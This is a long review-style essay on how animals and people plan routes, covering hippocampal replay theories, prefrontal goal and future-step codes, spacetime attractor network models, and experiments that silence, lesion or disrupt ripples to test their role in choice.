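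Gain depends on whether the update changes what the agent does. If left had already been worth 0.6, raising it to 1.0 would not change the agent's preference, and the gain would be zero. Lowering a value can also produce gain. If the value of left falls from 1.0 to 0.2 while right stays at 0.5, the agent switches to right and the gain is 0.18. This may explain why rats replay a path to a shock before avoiding that path.

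The theory can also explain the direction of replay. When an agent finds unexpected food, the greatest gain comes from updating the place just before it, then the place before that, so replay runs backwards. Before a run, need is greatest for the places ahead, so replay tends to run forwards. In 2007, Kamran Diba and Buzsáki had found this pattern in rats on a track. Of 887 forward events, 841 occurred before a run, and of 464 reverse events, 395 occurred after one.

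Larger rewards also increase reverse replay in rats but not forward replay, and Mattar and Daw reproduced this in simulations without fitting any parameters to the data. However, an agent can calculate the gain of an update only if it already knows what the update will do. They acknowledge that this is unrealistic, and offer the theory as an account of which memories would be best to replay, not of how the brain selects them.

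Rats in the eight-arm maze replayed old goals more than any other type of arm, which is harder to explain. Once a rat has learned that an arm no longer holds milk, replaying it should not change the rat's choices, so the gain should be close to zero. Need should also be low, because the rat seldom goes there. The old goal was unlikely to become useful again soon, since a new goal was almost always an arm that had not yet been the goal that session.

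Gillespie and colleagues argue on these grounds that replay probably does not make the value updates that drive behaviour. The rats also changed their choices within a few trials, while replay changed much more slowly. A supporter of the value account could reply that stored values fade and replay refreshes them, or that these values are only one influence on choice. But if replay refreshes values, the value account becomes so similar to the memory account that it may be impossible to tell them apart using recordings of this kind.

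### Planning in advance

Mattar and Daw regard all these updates as planning, including those an agent makes long before it needs to choose. *Exploring replay* (2025), which builds on their theory, also calls each update a planning computation, although the update changes a cached value. This use of "planning" comes from computer science, where a family of programs called Dyna learns from both real experience and replayed or simulated experience.

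Whether updating values offline counts as planning depends on what the animal works out. Suppose that on Monday a rat explores a passage from its nest to an empty courtyard. On Tuesday it enters the courtyard from the other side and finds food. While resting that night, it replays the passage followed by the courtyard and raises the cached value of entering the passage. On Wednesday it leaves the nest and enters the passage because of that value.

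The rat has never run from the nest to the food, so it could not have learned this value from a past run. It planned in advance, using a model to work out where the passage leads before acting. On Wednesday it only looked up the result, so an experimenter who recorded its brain as it left the nest would find no planning.

If the rat had instead run through the passage to food on Tuesday and replayed that same run at night, the replay would have raised the same value by learning from memory, without using a model to work out anything new. Updating values therefore counts as planning only when the animal uses a model to work out consequences it did not experience. Mattar and Daw's simulations cannot distinguish the two cases, because a remembered step and a simulated one are identical in a maze that never changes.

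A rat that plans in advance can also pass the devaluation test. If it becomes sick of pellets and then rests, it can lower the value of the pellet arm before it returns to the maze. Its first choice will then look like that of a rat that plans at the junction. Experimenters could tell the two apart by revealing the change only at the junction, for example with a sound that signals which arm now has food. A rat that plans in advance could then choose correctly only if it had prepared for both possibilities.

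Some evidence suggests that people plan in advance. *Offline replay supports planning in human reinforcement learning* (Momennejad, Otto and colleagues, 2018) reports a relationship between replay during rest and how well people later revised their choices. It also draws on the idea that surprising outcomes should prompt replay, since a surprise at one place may change the value of the places that lead to it.

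In the eight-arm maze, replay was not linked to the rat's next choice. This counts against planning at decision time, but a plan made in advance might affect a choice many trials later. That effect would be hard to detect because the rat would have replayed many other paths in the meantime.

### A network that chooses when to imagine

Planning at decision time lets an agent use the latest information, but it takes time. Jensen, Hennequin and Mattar built this delay into the artificial network they later compared with rats in the barrier maze. Each rollout, a sequence of actions the network simulated, delayed its next move, and the network learned through reward which delays were worthwhile.

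The result of a rollout changed only the network's ongoing activity, which then influenced its next move. It was not stored in the network's connections, as it would be in a network that learned cached values. The network therefore planned at decision time, and it could do so in a new maze.

Jensen, Hennequin and Mattar compared their network with 94 people who navigated an online maze whose walls and goal changed periodically. When the network simulated future actions helped to explain why people paused for longer in some situations than in others. The result supports the idea that people think for longer when thinking is more useful.

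The same idea offers another explanation for why rats in the eight-arm maze replayed remote places more before mistakes. Gillespie and colleagues suggest that the rats may have been uncertain or distracted at those times. An animal that plans when it is uncertain would replay more before its hardest choices, which are also the ones it is most likely to get wrong. More replay before mistakes is therefore not evidence against planning.

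But the network does not easily explain the content of the rats' replay. It draws its rollouts from its own policy, meaning the actions it is already likely to take. If an agent like this knew the current goal, its rollouts should mostly lead there, but the rats more often replayed the old goal. A correlation between rollouts and choices is also less informative when the same policy produces both.

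### Replay as map-building

*Constructing future behavior in the hippocampal formation through composition and replay* (2025) proposes that replay builds the brain's map of an environment. The theory starts from cells that fire when an animal is at a certain distance and direction from an object, a wall or a reward. The brain can reuse these cells in any environment, so a rat entering a new room does not have to relearn what it means for food to be three steps north.

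The rat still has to connect this knowledge to particular places. After finding food, it could do this by walking everywhere while keeping track of where the food is, but replay would be quicker. As a replayed sequence moves outward from the food, the hippocampus would link each place in the sequence with the direction and distance back. When the rat later arrived at one of those places, it could retrieve the direction and set off.

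The order of replay matters more for updating values than for building a map. Suppose a corridor has ten places, with food just beyond the last, and each update copies value from one place to the place before it. A replay that starts next to the food can update all ten places in one pass. A replay that runs towards the food would need ten passes, because each pass extends the value back by only one place. Map-building needs only one visit to each place, in any order, because the direction of the food from a place does not depend on how the sequence got there. Repeated replays would still help by averaging out the errors in tracking position that accumulate along each replay.

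The theory predicts that a cell that fires during replay from the food should start to fire at the replayed place when the rat next goes there. The researchers tested this in the recordings from the task with home and away wells. They located each cell's replay spikes using only the other cells, so the cell's existing place field could not influence the result. After replay at the home well, cells fired more at the places their replay spikes had represented, including places more than 50 centimetres from home. Replay elsewhere in the arena did not have this effect, even when the researchers compared events from similar times in the session.

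The difference between home and elsewhere is the most persuasive part of this result, since a general tendency for cells to gain new fields would have appeared in both places. But the analysis is correlational, so a cell might have begun to take part in replay because it was already forming a new field.

The researchers also looked for a map of obstacles in a four-room maze where some doors locked halfway through the experiment. Cells that fired outside their usual fields while the rat sat at a locked door were more likely to gain new fields. The researchers had too few cells to decode replay, so they used this firing as a proxy for it and described the result as suggestive.

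If replay builds maps in this way, it could matter a great deal for planning without taking part in the decision. Frank also favours a version of this idea, in which replay updates a map that another part of the brain later uses to choose. *A unifying account of replay as context-driven memory reactivation* similarly allows that decision-making systems could sometimes use replay.

Map-building could also reduce the need for planning. A rat that has already linked each place with the direction of Home can return from a new starting point by recalling that direction, without working out a route when it sets off. Replay at Home would then have prepared the rat several minutes before the run, and it could return even if it replayed nothing at the away well.

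## Goal and future-step codes in prefrontal cortex

In several accounts of replay, another part of the brain makes the choice, and the prefrontal cortex is the leading candidate. Animals can navigate without it in some tasks. Jensen and colleagues point out that mice without a cortex can solve spatial memory tasks, and that prefrontal damage doesn't impair learned responses to a stimulus. The damage has a larger effect when the rewarded choice changes, or when different goals matter at different times.

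Researchers have looked in the prefrontal cortex for goal codes and for activity that represents several future steps. A goal code is activity that identifies the animal's destination, separately from its current location and next action. Planning also requires a way to work out how to reach that destination.

### How to isolate a goal code

Suppose a rat starts in the south arm of a cross-shaped maze, hears a tone that means food is in the east arm, and turns right to get it. A prefrontal neuron fires just before the rat sets off. The neuron may signal the east arm, or it may signal the tone, the right turn or something else that went with the east arm on that trial. The experimenter can find out by keeping the food in the east arm and changing everything else.

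| What the neuron might signal instead | How to test it with the food still in the east arm |
|---|---|
| The right turn | Start the rat in the north arm, so that it has to turn left |
| The tone | Use a second sound that also means east |
| The expected reward | Change how much food the rat expects there |
| The place last visited | Vary which arm the rat visited on the previous trial |

A neuron that fires in all these conditions, but not when the food is in the west arm, is probably part of a goal code. Experimenters can apply the same logic to many neurons at once by training a decoder on some conditions and testing it on others.

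Many standard tasks cannot separate a goal code from a movement code. In *The dorsal and ventral hippocampus contribute differentially to spatial working memory* (Babl and Sigurdsson, 2025), mice visited one arm of a T-maze, waited 15 seconds, and then had to choose the other arm. As in other alternation tasks, memory of the last arm can look like a goal code on correct trials. Errors can separate the two, because when a mouse makes one, its last arm and its destination are the same. But the mouse's turn still matches its destination, so errors cannot separate a goal from a movement.

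Memory and goals seem to involve different neurons. MindBlog's *Future and previous goals represented by different neuronal population the prefrontal cortex* (2006) describes how Genovesio and colleagues recorded prefrontal neurons in monkeys that chose each goal based on the previous trial. The neurons reflected either the previous goal or the next one, but rarely both.

### A destination before departure

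*The orbitofrontal cortex maps future navigational goals* (Basu, Gebauer and colleagues, 2021) provides some of the clearest evidence for a goal code. The researchers recorded from the orbitofrontal cortex, the part of the prefrontal cortex just above the eyes, in four rats on a straight track with ten water wells. Only two wells gave water at a time, and the rats had to alternate between them. After a rat made at least six correct choices in a row, the researchers switched to a new pair of wells. The same well could therefore be the goal from either direction and from different starting points.

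With 68 to 328 neurons per session, a decoder could detect the next well from 1.1 seconds before the rat began to move. The activity kept signalling that well throughout the run, and signalled the wells the rat ran past much less. It switched straight from the starting well to the destination, whereas a replay sequence would pass through the places between them.

When a rat was about to go to the wrong well, activity at the start of the run signalled that well about as accurately as it signalled the right one on correct runs. So the neurons represented where the rat was going, not just where it should have gone. Many hippocampal studies failed to find this kind of trial-by-trial prediction.

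Basu and colleagues then disturbed the activity in three other rats with light pulses that made orbitofrontal neurons fire. Six seconds of pulses caused more errors when they started as the rat set off than when they started as it licked at a well. The rats had largely recovered by the next run, so they had probably not forgotten where the water was.

The timing of this effect suggests that orbitofrontal activity at departure helps determine where the rat goes. But the pulses made neurons fire regardless of which well they signalled. A content-specific intervention would instead activate, say, the pattern for well 7 as the rat set off for well 3, to see whether it ran on to well 7.

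The task also required very little planning. There was only one path, and a rat could always choose correctly by alternating between the two wells.

### Several steps at once

In 2006 Hajime Mushiake and colleagues studied monkeys performing a task that required several moves to reach a goal. According to Medical Xpress (2006), they wanted to know whether prefrontal neurons reflect the movements an animal will make or the events those movements will cause.

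*Inferential planning in the frontal cortex* describes monkeys that moved a cursor from the centre of a five-by-five maze to a goal. Different neurons in the lateral prefrontal cortex signalled the first, second and third moves before the monkey made any of them. For instance, one neuron might fire if the second move would be to the left, but not if the first would be. Activity in the primary motor cortex mainly reflected arm movements. The prefrontal neurons therefore represented the whole series of events on the screen at once.

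Similar activity occurs when an animal only has to remember a sequence, without working it out. Xie and colleagues showed monkeys three of six possible targets, one after another, and after a delay the monkeys had to look at them in the same order. During the delay, prefrontal activity divided into three nearly independent patterns, one for each position in the sequence. If a monkey in Mushiake's maze had memorised three moves for each familiar goal, its prefrontal cortex could have stored them in the same way.

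A later experiment showed that these patterns depend on what the monkey is going to do. The monkeys saw two targets in sequence, and then a cue indicated whether to look at them in the same order or in reverse. The pattern for the first target on forward trials matched the pattern for the second target on reverse trials, and in both cases this was the target the monkey would look at first. The monkeys had converted the targets into a series of future actions. This is more than storing what they saw, but reversing a list does not require a model of what the actions would lead to.

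*A cellular basis for mapping behavioural structure* (El-Gaby, Harris and colleagues, 2024) reports a code for future steps in mice. Thirteen mice learned to collect water at four places on a three-by-three grid, going from A to B to C to D and then back to A. The places changed from one task to the next, but the loop stayed the same. After many tasks, the mice often took the shortest route from D to A on the first trial of a new one, even though they had not yet made that trip in it.

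El-Gaby and colleagues recorded from the medial frontal cortex in seven of the mice and found that 74% of the neurons tracked progress towards the next reward, wherever it was. One of these neurons might fire halfway through both a short trip and a long one. This activity does not identify the goal, so it is not a goal code.

Some of these neurons were more specific, and fired at a fixed point in the loop after the mouse had taken a particular step. Suppose that one neuron fires when the mouse gets water in the top left corner, and three others fire one, two and three rewards later. Activity passes along this chain as the mouse goes round the loop. When the activity reaches the end of the chain, the mouse is due back in the corner. El-Gaby and colleagues call a chain like this a memory buffer. Each step has its own buffer, and the position of the activity in it shows how soon the mouse will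 repeat that step. Together, the buffers represent the whole series of future steps.

This method works because the steps form a loop, so the mouse has already taken every step that lies ahead. The first trip from D to A is an exception, which makes it better evidence that the mice inferred something. But a mouse that had learned the rule "after the fourth reward, go back to the first" could make the same trip without comparing the consequences of different actions.

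### Missing sequences in mice and routes in people

The prefrontal cortex might also plan with rapid sequences, as some researchers think the hippocampus does. Shabani, Muysers and colleagues (2026), in *Formation of task representations and replay in mouse medial prefrontal cortex*, looked for such sequences in four mice over eight weeks. At the start of each run in an M-shaped maze, a mouse smelled either vanilla or coconut, which signaled whether to go left or right for a reward. If the mice planned their runs with sequences, the sequences should have appeared while they sniffed.

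Shabani and colleagues measured calcium signals, an indirect sign of neural firing. They searched half-second windows around bursts of activity for neurons that fired in a consistent order, then decoded positions from the bursts. During sniffing, they found no sequences that ran along the upcoming path more often than expected by chance. Forward sequences occurred at the reward, but only after the mice had learned the task. Shabani and colleagues conclude that rapid prefrontal sequences are more likely to help the animal evaluate what it has done than plan what to do next.

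During sniffing, the combinations of neurons active together still carried information about the correct arm. However, each smell was always paired with the same arm, so these combinations could simply represent the smell, as Shabani and colleagues suggest. Using a second smell for each arm would have helped separate the cue from the goal.

The absence of sequences is only modest evidence against planning. Shabani and colleagues acknowledge that calcium imaging may miss weak activity, and that activity related to sniffing may hide activity related to planning. The mice also had only one choice to make, and a fixed rule to follow. If the prefrontal cortex represents all the steps of a plan at once, as the recordings from monkeys suggest, it could plan without producing a sequence.

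An imaging experiment in people did use two cues for each goal. In *Prospective representation of navigational goals in the human hippocampus* (2016), Brown, Carr and colleagues scanned 17 people who had learned five places in a virtual environment, each with its own pair of abstract images. On each of 160 trials, participants saw one of the images, planned the shortest route to its place and then navigated there. The images no longer appeared at the places, so participants had to rely on memory.

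A decoder using hippocampal activity during planning identified the goal 29.4% of the time, compared with about 20% for guessing. The goal was never the person's starting place, but ruling that place out would raise the success rate of guessing to only 25%. The decoder's most common error was to identify the place the person would pass on the way to the goal. This suggests that people represented part of the route as well as the destination.

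Brown and colleagues also decoded the goal from the orbitofrontal cortex, as Basu and colleagues later did in rats. Activity in the frontopolar cortex, at the very front of the brain, was higher on trials with stronger evidence of the goal in the hippocampus. This fits the idea that the prefrontal cortex directs the hippocampus during planning, but the correlation does not show which region influenced the other. The participants made so few mistakes that the experiment could hardly test whether the decoded goal predicted errors. Brain imaging is also too slow to show whether people represented the route step by step or all at once.

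### A platform that moved 27 degrees

Lee, Cho and Jo (2026), in *The medial prefrontal cortex is required for prospective navigation*, used lesions to test whether an animal needs its prefrontal cortex to find a future goal, which recordings cannot show. Their rats had to find a platform hidden just under the surface of a pool of dark water. On the first trial of each day, the platform was in an unpredictable place. On each of the next three trials, it moved 27 degrees around a circle, always clockwise for some rats and always anticlockwise for others.

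Each move shifted the platform about 22 centimetres. In a pilot study with smaller moves, rats had often found the new position by accident while searching around the old one. The rats started from a different point at the edge of the pool on each trial, so they could not repeat the previous swim.

Lee and colleagues first checked that rats without lesions could use the sequence of platform positions. From the second day on, 11 rats trained on the sequence found the platform faster than 11 rats given the same four positions each day in a shuffled order.

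In the main experiment, 11 rats received a toxin that destroyed neurons in the medial prefrontal cortex, and another 11 received it in the anterior cingulate cortex, a neighbouring region. Thirteen sham rats had the same surgery without the toxin. The lesions covered about three quarters of the target region on average. From the second day, the rats with medial prefrontal lesions took longer to find the platform than the sham rats, and by the fourth day they were also slower than the rats with cingulate lesions. The cingulate group did not differ significantly from the sham group on any day.

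The rats with medial prefrontal lesions swam as fast as the others and visited the platform's previous position about as often. They also performed normally in a second task, in which the platform stayed in one place all day. They therefore seem to have remembered where the platform had been but had trouble using this to work out where it would be next. Their memory might also have suffered if they had known the pool less well. Lee and colleagues let all the rats explore it for a week beforehand because their earlier work suggested that familiarity can preserve this kind of memory after prefrontal damage.

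It is less clear whether this deficit was in planning. The rats without lesions could predict where the platform would be, which takes more than remembering its last position. But they could have done this with a single rule, which was to go one step further round the circle on each trial. Some swam to the old position first and then to the new one, which a rat could do without working out where different actions lead. Others swam directly to the new position, which probably requires combining the rule with a map of the pool.

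Lee and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment cannot separate learning the rule from using it. The rats were lesioned before training, so they never had a chance to learn the sequence with an intact prefrontal cortex. A platform that moves may also be harder to find than one that stays put. The results from the cingulate group make it unlikely that damage anywhere in frontal cortex would have had the same effect, but they do not rule out an effect of difficulty.

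Experimenters could address both problems by training intact rats, then silencing the medial prefrontal cortex on a few trials. On some of those trials, they could place a barrier between the rat and the platform, with a short way round on one side and a long way on the other. If silencing made the rats choose the long way even when the platform had not moved, the region probably helps them plan routes. If silencing affected only the search for a moving platform, the region is more likely involved in using the rule.

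### A network that settles on a whole route

Activity that represents several steps at once could be a plan or just a memorised list. Jensen and colleagues propose a mechanism, called a spacetime attractor, by which such activity could compute the steps as well as store them. An attractor is a pattern of activity that a network settles into and returns to after a small disturbance.

The network has a separate population of neurons for each time step. One population represents where the animal is now, the next where it will be after one move, and so on. Every population has a neuron for each place. If the courtyard neuron is active in the third-move population, the network represents the animal being in the courtyard after three moves.

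Each neuron excites the neurons in the populations before and after its own that represent places one move away on the map. Neurons within a population inhibit each other, because the animal can be in only one place at a time.

The population for the present receives the animal's current location as input, and each later population receives the rewards that will be available at that time. Jensen and colleagues give the example of a restaurant booking in two hours and a cinema ticket for four hours from now. The population for two hours ahead receives input indicating a reward at the restaurant, and the one for four hours ahead receives input indicating a reward at the cinema. From these inputs, the network settles on a route that reaches each place at the right time.

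When the activity has settled, it satisfies

r(δ, i) ∝ exp(βR(δ, i)) × Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ r(δ−1, j) × Σₖ Aₖᵢ r(δ+1, k)

Here r(δ, i) is the activity of the neuron that represents being at place i after δ moves, R(δ, i) is the reward there at that time, and β sets how much rewards matter. Aᵢⱼ is 1 if the animal can get from place j to place i in one move, and 0 otherwise. The first sum measures how well place i follows from the step before, and the second measures how well it leads to the step after. Because the formula multiplies these terms, the neuron for a place the animal cannot reach in time has no activity, however large the reward there.

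Suppose a rat can go left or right and cannot turn back. Its second move takes it from the left side to food, or from the right side to an empty corner. The reward input multiplies activity for the food by 3 and activity for the corner by 1. Both routes start with half of the activity. In the second-move population, the food gets 3 × 0.5 and the corner gets 1 × 0.5, or 75% and 25% of the total. This feeds back to the first-move population, where left also rises to 75%. In the next round, the food gets 3 × 0.75 and the corner gets 0.25, so the food's share rises to 90%, then to 96% in the round after that.

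The rat therefore goes left because of food two moves away. The routes compete, and the network settles on both steps of the better one together, without tracing either route from start to finish. After each move, the whole pattern shifts by one population, so the second step becomes the first and the rat can continue without planning again.

Jensen and colleagues built this network by hand, so it shows that the mechanism can work but not that a brain would develop it. They therefore also trained ordinary recurrent networks, in which neurons feed back on each other. They used gradient descent, which gradually adjusts the connections to reduce errors. The networks had to collect as much reward as possible in six moves on a four-by-four grid, where the reward at every place changed with every move. The training assessed only the next move and did not require the networks to represent later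 ones.

The trained networks nevertheless represented future places much as the hand-built network did. The connections between the activity for one step and the activity for the next also matched the layout of the maze, with a correlation of 0.91. The correlation with the layouts of other mazes was also high, at 0.72, presumably because mazes on the same grid share many connections.

Jensen and colleagues then stimulated a trained network that had settled on the better of two good routes. Strongly stimulating the units for one place on the other route, at one future step, switched the network to that whole route. Weak stimulation changed nothing. When the strong stimulation stopped, the trained network returned to the better route, while the hand-built network stayed on the worse route.

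Networks that trained on a different maze in every trial learned to represent moves between places. Information about a wall suppressed the moves that the wall blocked, so the networks could plan in a new maze without changing their connections.

Networks trained on easier tasks, such as reaching a stationary goal, did not reliably develop a spacetime attractor. Most of the animal experiments described here resemble these easier tasks. Rats that alternate between two wells may not need a spacetime attractor, so failing to find one in them would be weak evidence against the theory.

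### Whether the reward inputs already contain the plan

In a published review of the paper by Jensen and colleagues, a reviewer objects that most of the planning may be done before the network starts, because its reward inputs already specify what each place will be worth at each future moment. The reviewer argues that computing these inputs should be part of planning, and asks how they could depend on actions the animal has not yet taken.

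In the published paper, Jensen and colleagues respond by limiting what they try to explain. They assume that the animal knows the future rewards and that its surroundings change independently of its actions. Another process can then estimate the rewards separately, much as a person can look up film times before deciding how to get to the cinema. In their main analyses, they also removed the reward inputs once the trained networks began to move, so the networks could not have read each move from those inputs. But this only shows that the networks could store a route, because they still had all the reward inputs when they chose it.

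The objection seems too strong for the six-move task. The network receives 96 rewards, one for each of 16 places at each of six steps, and these do not indicate which places are connected. Picking the most rewarding place at each step would usually produce a series of places that the animal could not travel between. The task requires planning in the strict sense, because the network has to find a route that the map allows and sometimes accept a smaller reward now to reach a larger one later.

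The objection is more convincing when the goal moves, because the inputs then specify where the goal will be at every step. An animal chasing prey would have to predict this for itself, and the prey might change course in response. Jensen and colleagues suggest ways to extend the network to problems like these. In one, for a maze with a locked door, activity for picking up the key at one step would allow activity for going through the door at a later step. The idea is reasonable, but their reported results come from surroundings that did not respond to the agent.

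A second reviewer questioned whether the mechanism would work for long plans, since each additional step needs another population of neurons. Jensen and colleagues propose combining a network that plans in large steps with one that fills in the details. The brain would have to learn which large steps to use, and the theory does not yet explain how.

### Telling a plan from a list

*Inferential planning in the frontal cortex* arrives at a similar mechanism by treating planning as inference, in which the brain knows the start and the goal and has to infer the series of actions most likely to connect them. Neural populations representing different steps exchange signals until they settle on a consistent series.

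The paper simulates Mushiake's task with 60 neurons, four for each of five options (the four directions and staying put) at each of three steps. When the goal appears, the possible moves at each step compete. Activity for the winning first move rises fastest, and then the neurons for all three winning moves stay active together, much as they did in the monkeys. A version of the model reproduces neural activity in monkeys that only had to remember three targets.

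Both theories explain why a planning circuit would represent all the steps at once. Information has to travel back from the goal as well as forward from the start. If activity for the first step had faded by the time the circuit worked out the third, the circuit could not use the third step to revise the first.

The theories differ mainly in their details and evidence. The spacetime attractor represents places, and the best evidence for it is that trained networks developed a similar solution without being designed to. The inferential model represents both places and actions, and includes a lower level that converts each planned move into a motor command. It has been compared more closely with recordings from monkeys, but its designers chose some of its features to match those recordings and gave it prior expectations about which sequences of moves the maze allows. Its close match to the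 data is therefore weaker evidence for the model than it seems.

One model can reproduce both planning and memory, which also makes planning harder to detect. If the same circuit can either work out a series of steps or just store one, recordings of the finished series may look the same in both cases. The difference should appear in how the steps affect each other. Suppose a monkey is about to move a cursor up, left and left when a wall it has never encountered appears across the last step. If the monkey is planning and the best route now begins in another direction, activity for the first move should change before the monkey moves, which would not happen if it had only stored the list of steps.

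Stimulation could provide a stronger test. Jensen and colleagues predict that activating prefrontal neurons for a place at a particular future step will make the animal more likely to be there at that time. If the circuit is planning, activating the neurons for a place at the third step should also change the first two steps so that they lead there. If it is only storing a list, only the third step should change, which could leave the monkey with a series of moves it cannot carry out.

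## What disrupting and stimulating the activity shows about choice

Experimenters have destroyed, silenced and stimulated parts of the hippocampus to find out whether an animal's choices depend on hippocampal activity. The animals often do worse afterwards, but this can happen for reasons that have little to do with planning.

### Four causal claims

Depending on its design, an experiment of this kind can support one or more of four claims:

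- *Region.* The animal needs the hippocampus to choose well.
- *Event type.* The animal needs a particular kind of hippocampal activity, such as ripples or theta sweeps.
- *Timing.* The animal needs this activity at the moment of choice, and not only earlier, while it is learning.
- *Content.* The path or goal that the activity represents helps to decide what the animal chooses.

The region claim is the easiest to support, but it is the least informative because an animal also uses its hippocampus to know where it is and to remember recent events. Showing that replay before a choice guides that choice requires evidence for both the timing claim and the content claim.

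### Silencing the whole region

Kevin Miller, Matthew Botvinick and Carlos Brody (2017) tested whether rats need the hippocampus to plan. They adapted a two-step task that psychologists use with people. *Value representations in the rodent orbitofrontal cortex drive learning, not choice* describes the rat version. The rat first pokes its nose into one of two choice ports, A or B. For some rats, A opens the left outcome port 80% of the time and the right one 20%, while B reverses these odds. The rat then pokes the open port and may get water. One outcome port gives water on 80% of visits and the other on 20%, and these odds swap at unpredictable intervals.

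Suppose the rat chooses A, which usually opens the left port, but this time the right port opens and gives water. A rat that relies on cached values will tend to choose A again, because A has just led to water. A planner will switch to B, which is more likely to open the right port. If the rat believes that the right port now gives water 80% of the time and the left port 20%, the probability of water is 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32 for A and 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68 for B.

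Trained rats mostly chose as a planner would. Miller and colleagues then infused muscimol, a drug that silences neurons for hours, into the dorsal hippocampus or the orbitofrontal cortex of six rats. Silencing either region made the rats rely less on planning, according to a review of the experiment in *The Importance of Common Currency Tasks in Translational Psychiatry*.

This is good evidence for the region claim, with two reservations. The odds linking choice ports to outcome ports never changed for a given rat. With long training, a rat could therefore learn the rule "after water on the right, choose B", which produces the same choices as planning but doesn't require working out any consequences. The drug also acted for the whole session, so it may have impaired the rats' learning about the outcome ports and left the choice process intact. Later work with the same task found that value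 signals in the orbitofrontal cortex drive learning, not choice. Something similar may be true of the hippocampus. When experimenters silenced CA1 in mice foraging in a modified T-maze, the mice were slower to update the value of the side they had chosen, but they still used their values normally when choosing.

The hippocampus also seems to matter more at some stages of training than at others. In outcome devaluation tests with levers, rats with a silenced dorsal hippocampus fail to avoid the devalued food if they have only just learned to press the levers, but pass after more training. *Dorsal, but not ventral, hippocampal inactivation alters deliberation in rats* examines how rats paused and looked around at choice points while switching to a new rule. Muscimol subtly changed this behaviour when given in the dorsal hippocampus, but not in the ventral hippocampus.

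Light can silence neurons for much shorter periods than a drug can. In *Hippocampal reactivation of planned trajectories is required for effective goal choice*, rats had to remember a location in an arena, some by using their surroundings, as if with a map, and others by using directions relative to their own bodies. Silencing the hippocampus with light while the rats were deciding where to go impaired those that used the map but not the others. This difference suggests that the light did not just confuse the rats or make them clumsy.

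This is stronger evidence than the muscimol result because it shows that rats need the hippocampus at the moment they make a map-based choice. But the light was not specific to the reactivated trajectories named in the paper's title, so the rats may have chosen badly because they no longer knew where they were or could not recall the right place.

Experimenters can use ultrasound to alter activity deep in the human brain. In a first experiment in *Causal role of human hippocampus in relational structure learning and inference* (Pan, D’Ambrogio and colleagues, *Nature Human Behaviour*, November 2026), 36 participants inferred new relationships from ones they already knew, which helped them adapt when the environment changed. Brain scans showed that the hippocampus represented the structure of these relationships consistently. Ultrasound aimed at the hippocampus then disrupted the inferences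 in 20 people.

According to *Causal necessity of human hippocampus for structure-based inference in learning*, a preprint of the same work, the ultrasound did not affect the tissue above the hippocampus. The researchers also trained artificial networks on similar tasks, and disabling the units that represented the structure produced a similar deficit. Pan (2025), in an earlier conference paper, describes the effect of the ultrasound as impaired learning of the transition structure, meaning which states lead to which. Planning requires this knowledge. The experiment therefore supports the claim that people need the hippocampus to build or extend a model of the world, but it does not show whether they need it to choose with a model they already have.

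### Cutting ripples short

Jadhav, Kemere and colleagues (2012), in *Awake Hippocampal Sharp-Wave Ripples Support Spatial Memory*, studied a type of event, the awake sharp-wave ripple, rather than a whole brain region. They used the W-shaped track on which Shin and colleagues later recorded replay. On inbound trials the rat returns to the centre, and on outbound trials it has to remember which side it last visited and go to the other. Kim and Frank (2009), in *Hippocampal Lesions Impair Rapid Learning of a Continuous Spatial Alternation Task*, had already compared six rats with hippocampal lesions and four with sham surgery on this track. The rats with lesions learned both parts of the task more slowly, but did eventually learn them.

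Jadhav and colleagues monitored CA1 for ripples while the rats were on the track. Each time the equipment detected one, it sent a pulse of current into fibres that carry signals from CA3 to CA1. The pulse ended the ripple within 25 milliseconds of its start and suppressed firing in CA1 for about 100 milliseconds. Six rats received these pulses during two 15-minute sessions a day for eight days. Four control rats received the same pulses 150 to 200 milliseconds late, when the ripple was usually over, and another four had no implant.

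All six rats in the disruption group learned the outbound rule more slowly than all eight controls, and all six were still performing worse on the last two days. The probability of such a complete separation by chance is below 0.0007. The two groups did equally well on inbound trials.

The pulses do not seem to have damaged the rats' map. Place fields were as stable between sessions in the disruption group as in the rats with delayed pulses (mean correlations of 0.80 and 0.81), and cells with overlapping fields still fired together during later rest. So the experiment is good evidence for the event-type claim that rats need waking ripples, or something that happens during them, to master the part of the task that depends on recent memory.

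Antonio Fernández-Ruiz and colleagues (2019) lengthened ripples instead of disrupting them. They found that rats had more long ripples when a task required memory. While rats were learning a maze, the researchers used light to lengthen ripples that had already begun, and the rats then performed better. Triggering ripples at random times did not help, which suggests that the light worked by letting the rats' own sequences continue. The longer ripples recruited additional cells with fields on the arms of the maze. But the researchers did not control which arm these cells represented, so this result also supports only the claim that ripples, as a type of event, help performance.

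### Rats that did just as well without ripples

Jadhav and colleagues disrupted ripples throughout training, so their rats may have had trouble learning the rule, remembering the last side or choosing the next one. In *Disruption of awake sharp-wave ripples does not affect memorization of locations*, Deceuninck, Kloosterman and de la Prida (2024) tried to separate these possibilities by disrupting ripples only after rats had learned the rules of a task. The rats still had to remember a new set of places on every trial or every day, so they could not rely on old memories.

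In one task, five rats visited four randomly chosen arms of an eight-arm maze, left for a short interval, and then had to visit the other four. On about a third of the trials, pulses cut short the ripples detected in both phases. The rats completed 68% of these trials without a mistake, compared with 73% of trials with delayed pulses and 72% without pulses. When they made mistakes, they tended to go back to the arms they had visited earliest, whether or not their ripples had been cut short.

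In another task, the four arms containing food changed each day, and five rats had 25 trials to learn them. In the last ten trials, the rats needed an average of 4.42 visits to find all the food in sessions with disruption, 4.32 with delayed pulses and 4.43 without pulses; the minimum was 4. They learned the arms after about 11 trials with disruption and after 9 or 10 in the control sessions, a difference that chance could easily explain. A third task also showed no effect.

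Deceuninck and colleagues looked for signs that the rats were compensating. The rats did not run more slowly in the centre of the maze, where they chose the next arm, or take longer over each visit. In the two-phase task, they also did not produce ripples at a higher rate.

These results are evidence against the timing claim for ripples, at least in memory tasks, but they do not rule out a modest effect. The two-phase task had 147 trials with disruption and 305 without. By a standard calculation that treats the trials as independent, the data are compatible with effects ranging from a drop of about 14 percentage points to a gain of about 5.

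### Reconciling the results

Deceuninck and colleagues conclude that waking ripples probably affect behaviour gradually, over hours or longer. This would explain most of the difference from the W-track results. Jadhav and colleagues disrupted ripples in rats that were learning a new rule over eight days, so a small loss each day could add up. The rats in the eight-arm maze already knew the rules. In the two-phase task, trials with and without disruption were also mixed, so any slow harm would have affected both and would not have shown up when they were compared.

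Ripples during rest can affect later performance. *Selective suppression of hippocampal ripples impairs spatial memory* (2009) reports that rats did worse on a memory task when experimenters eliminated their ripples in the period after training, well before the affected choices.

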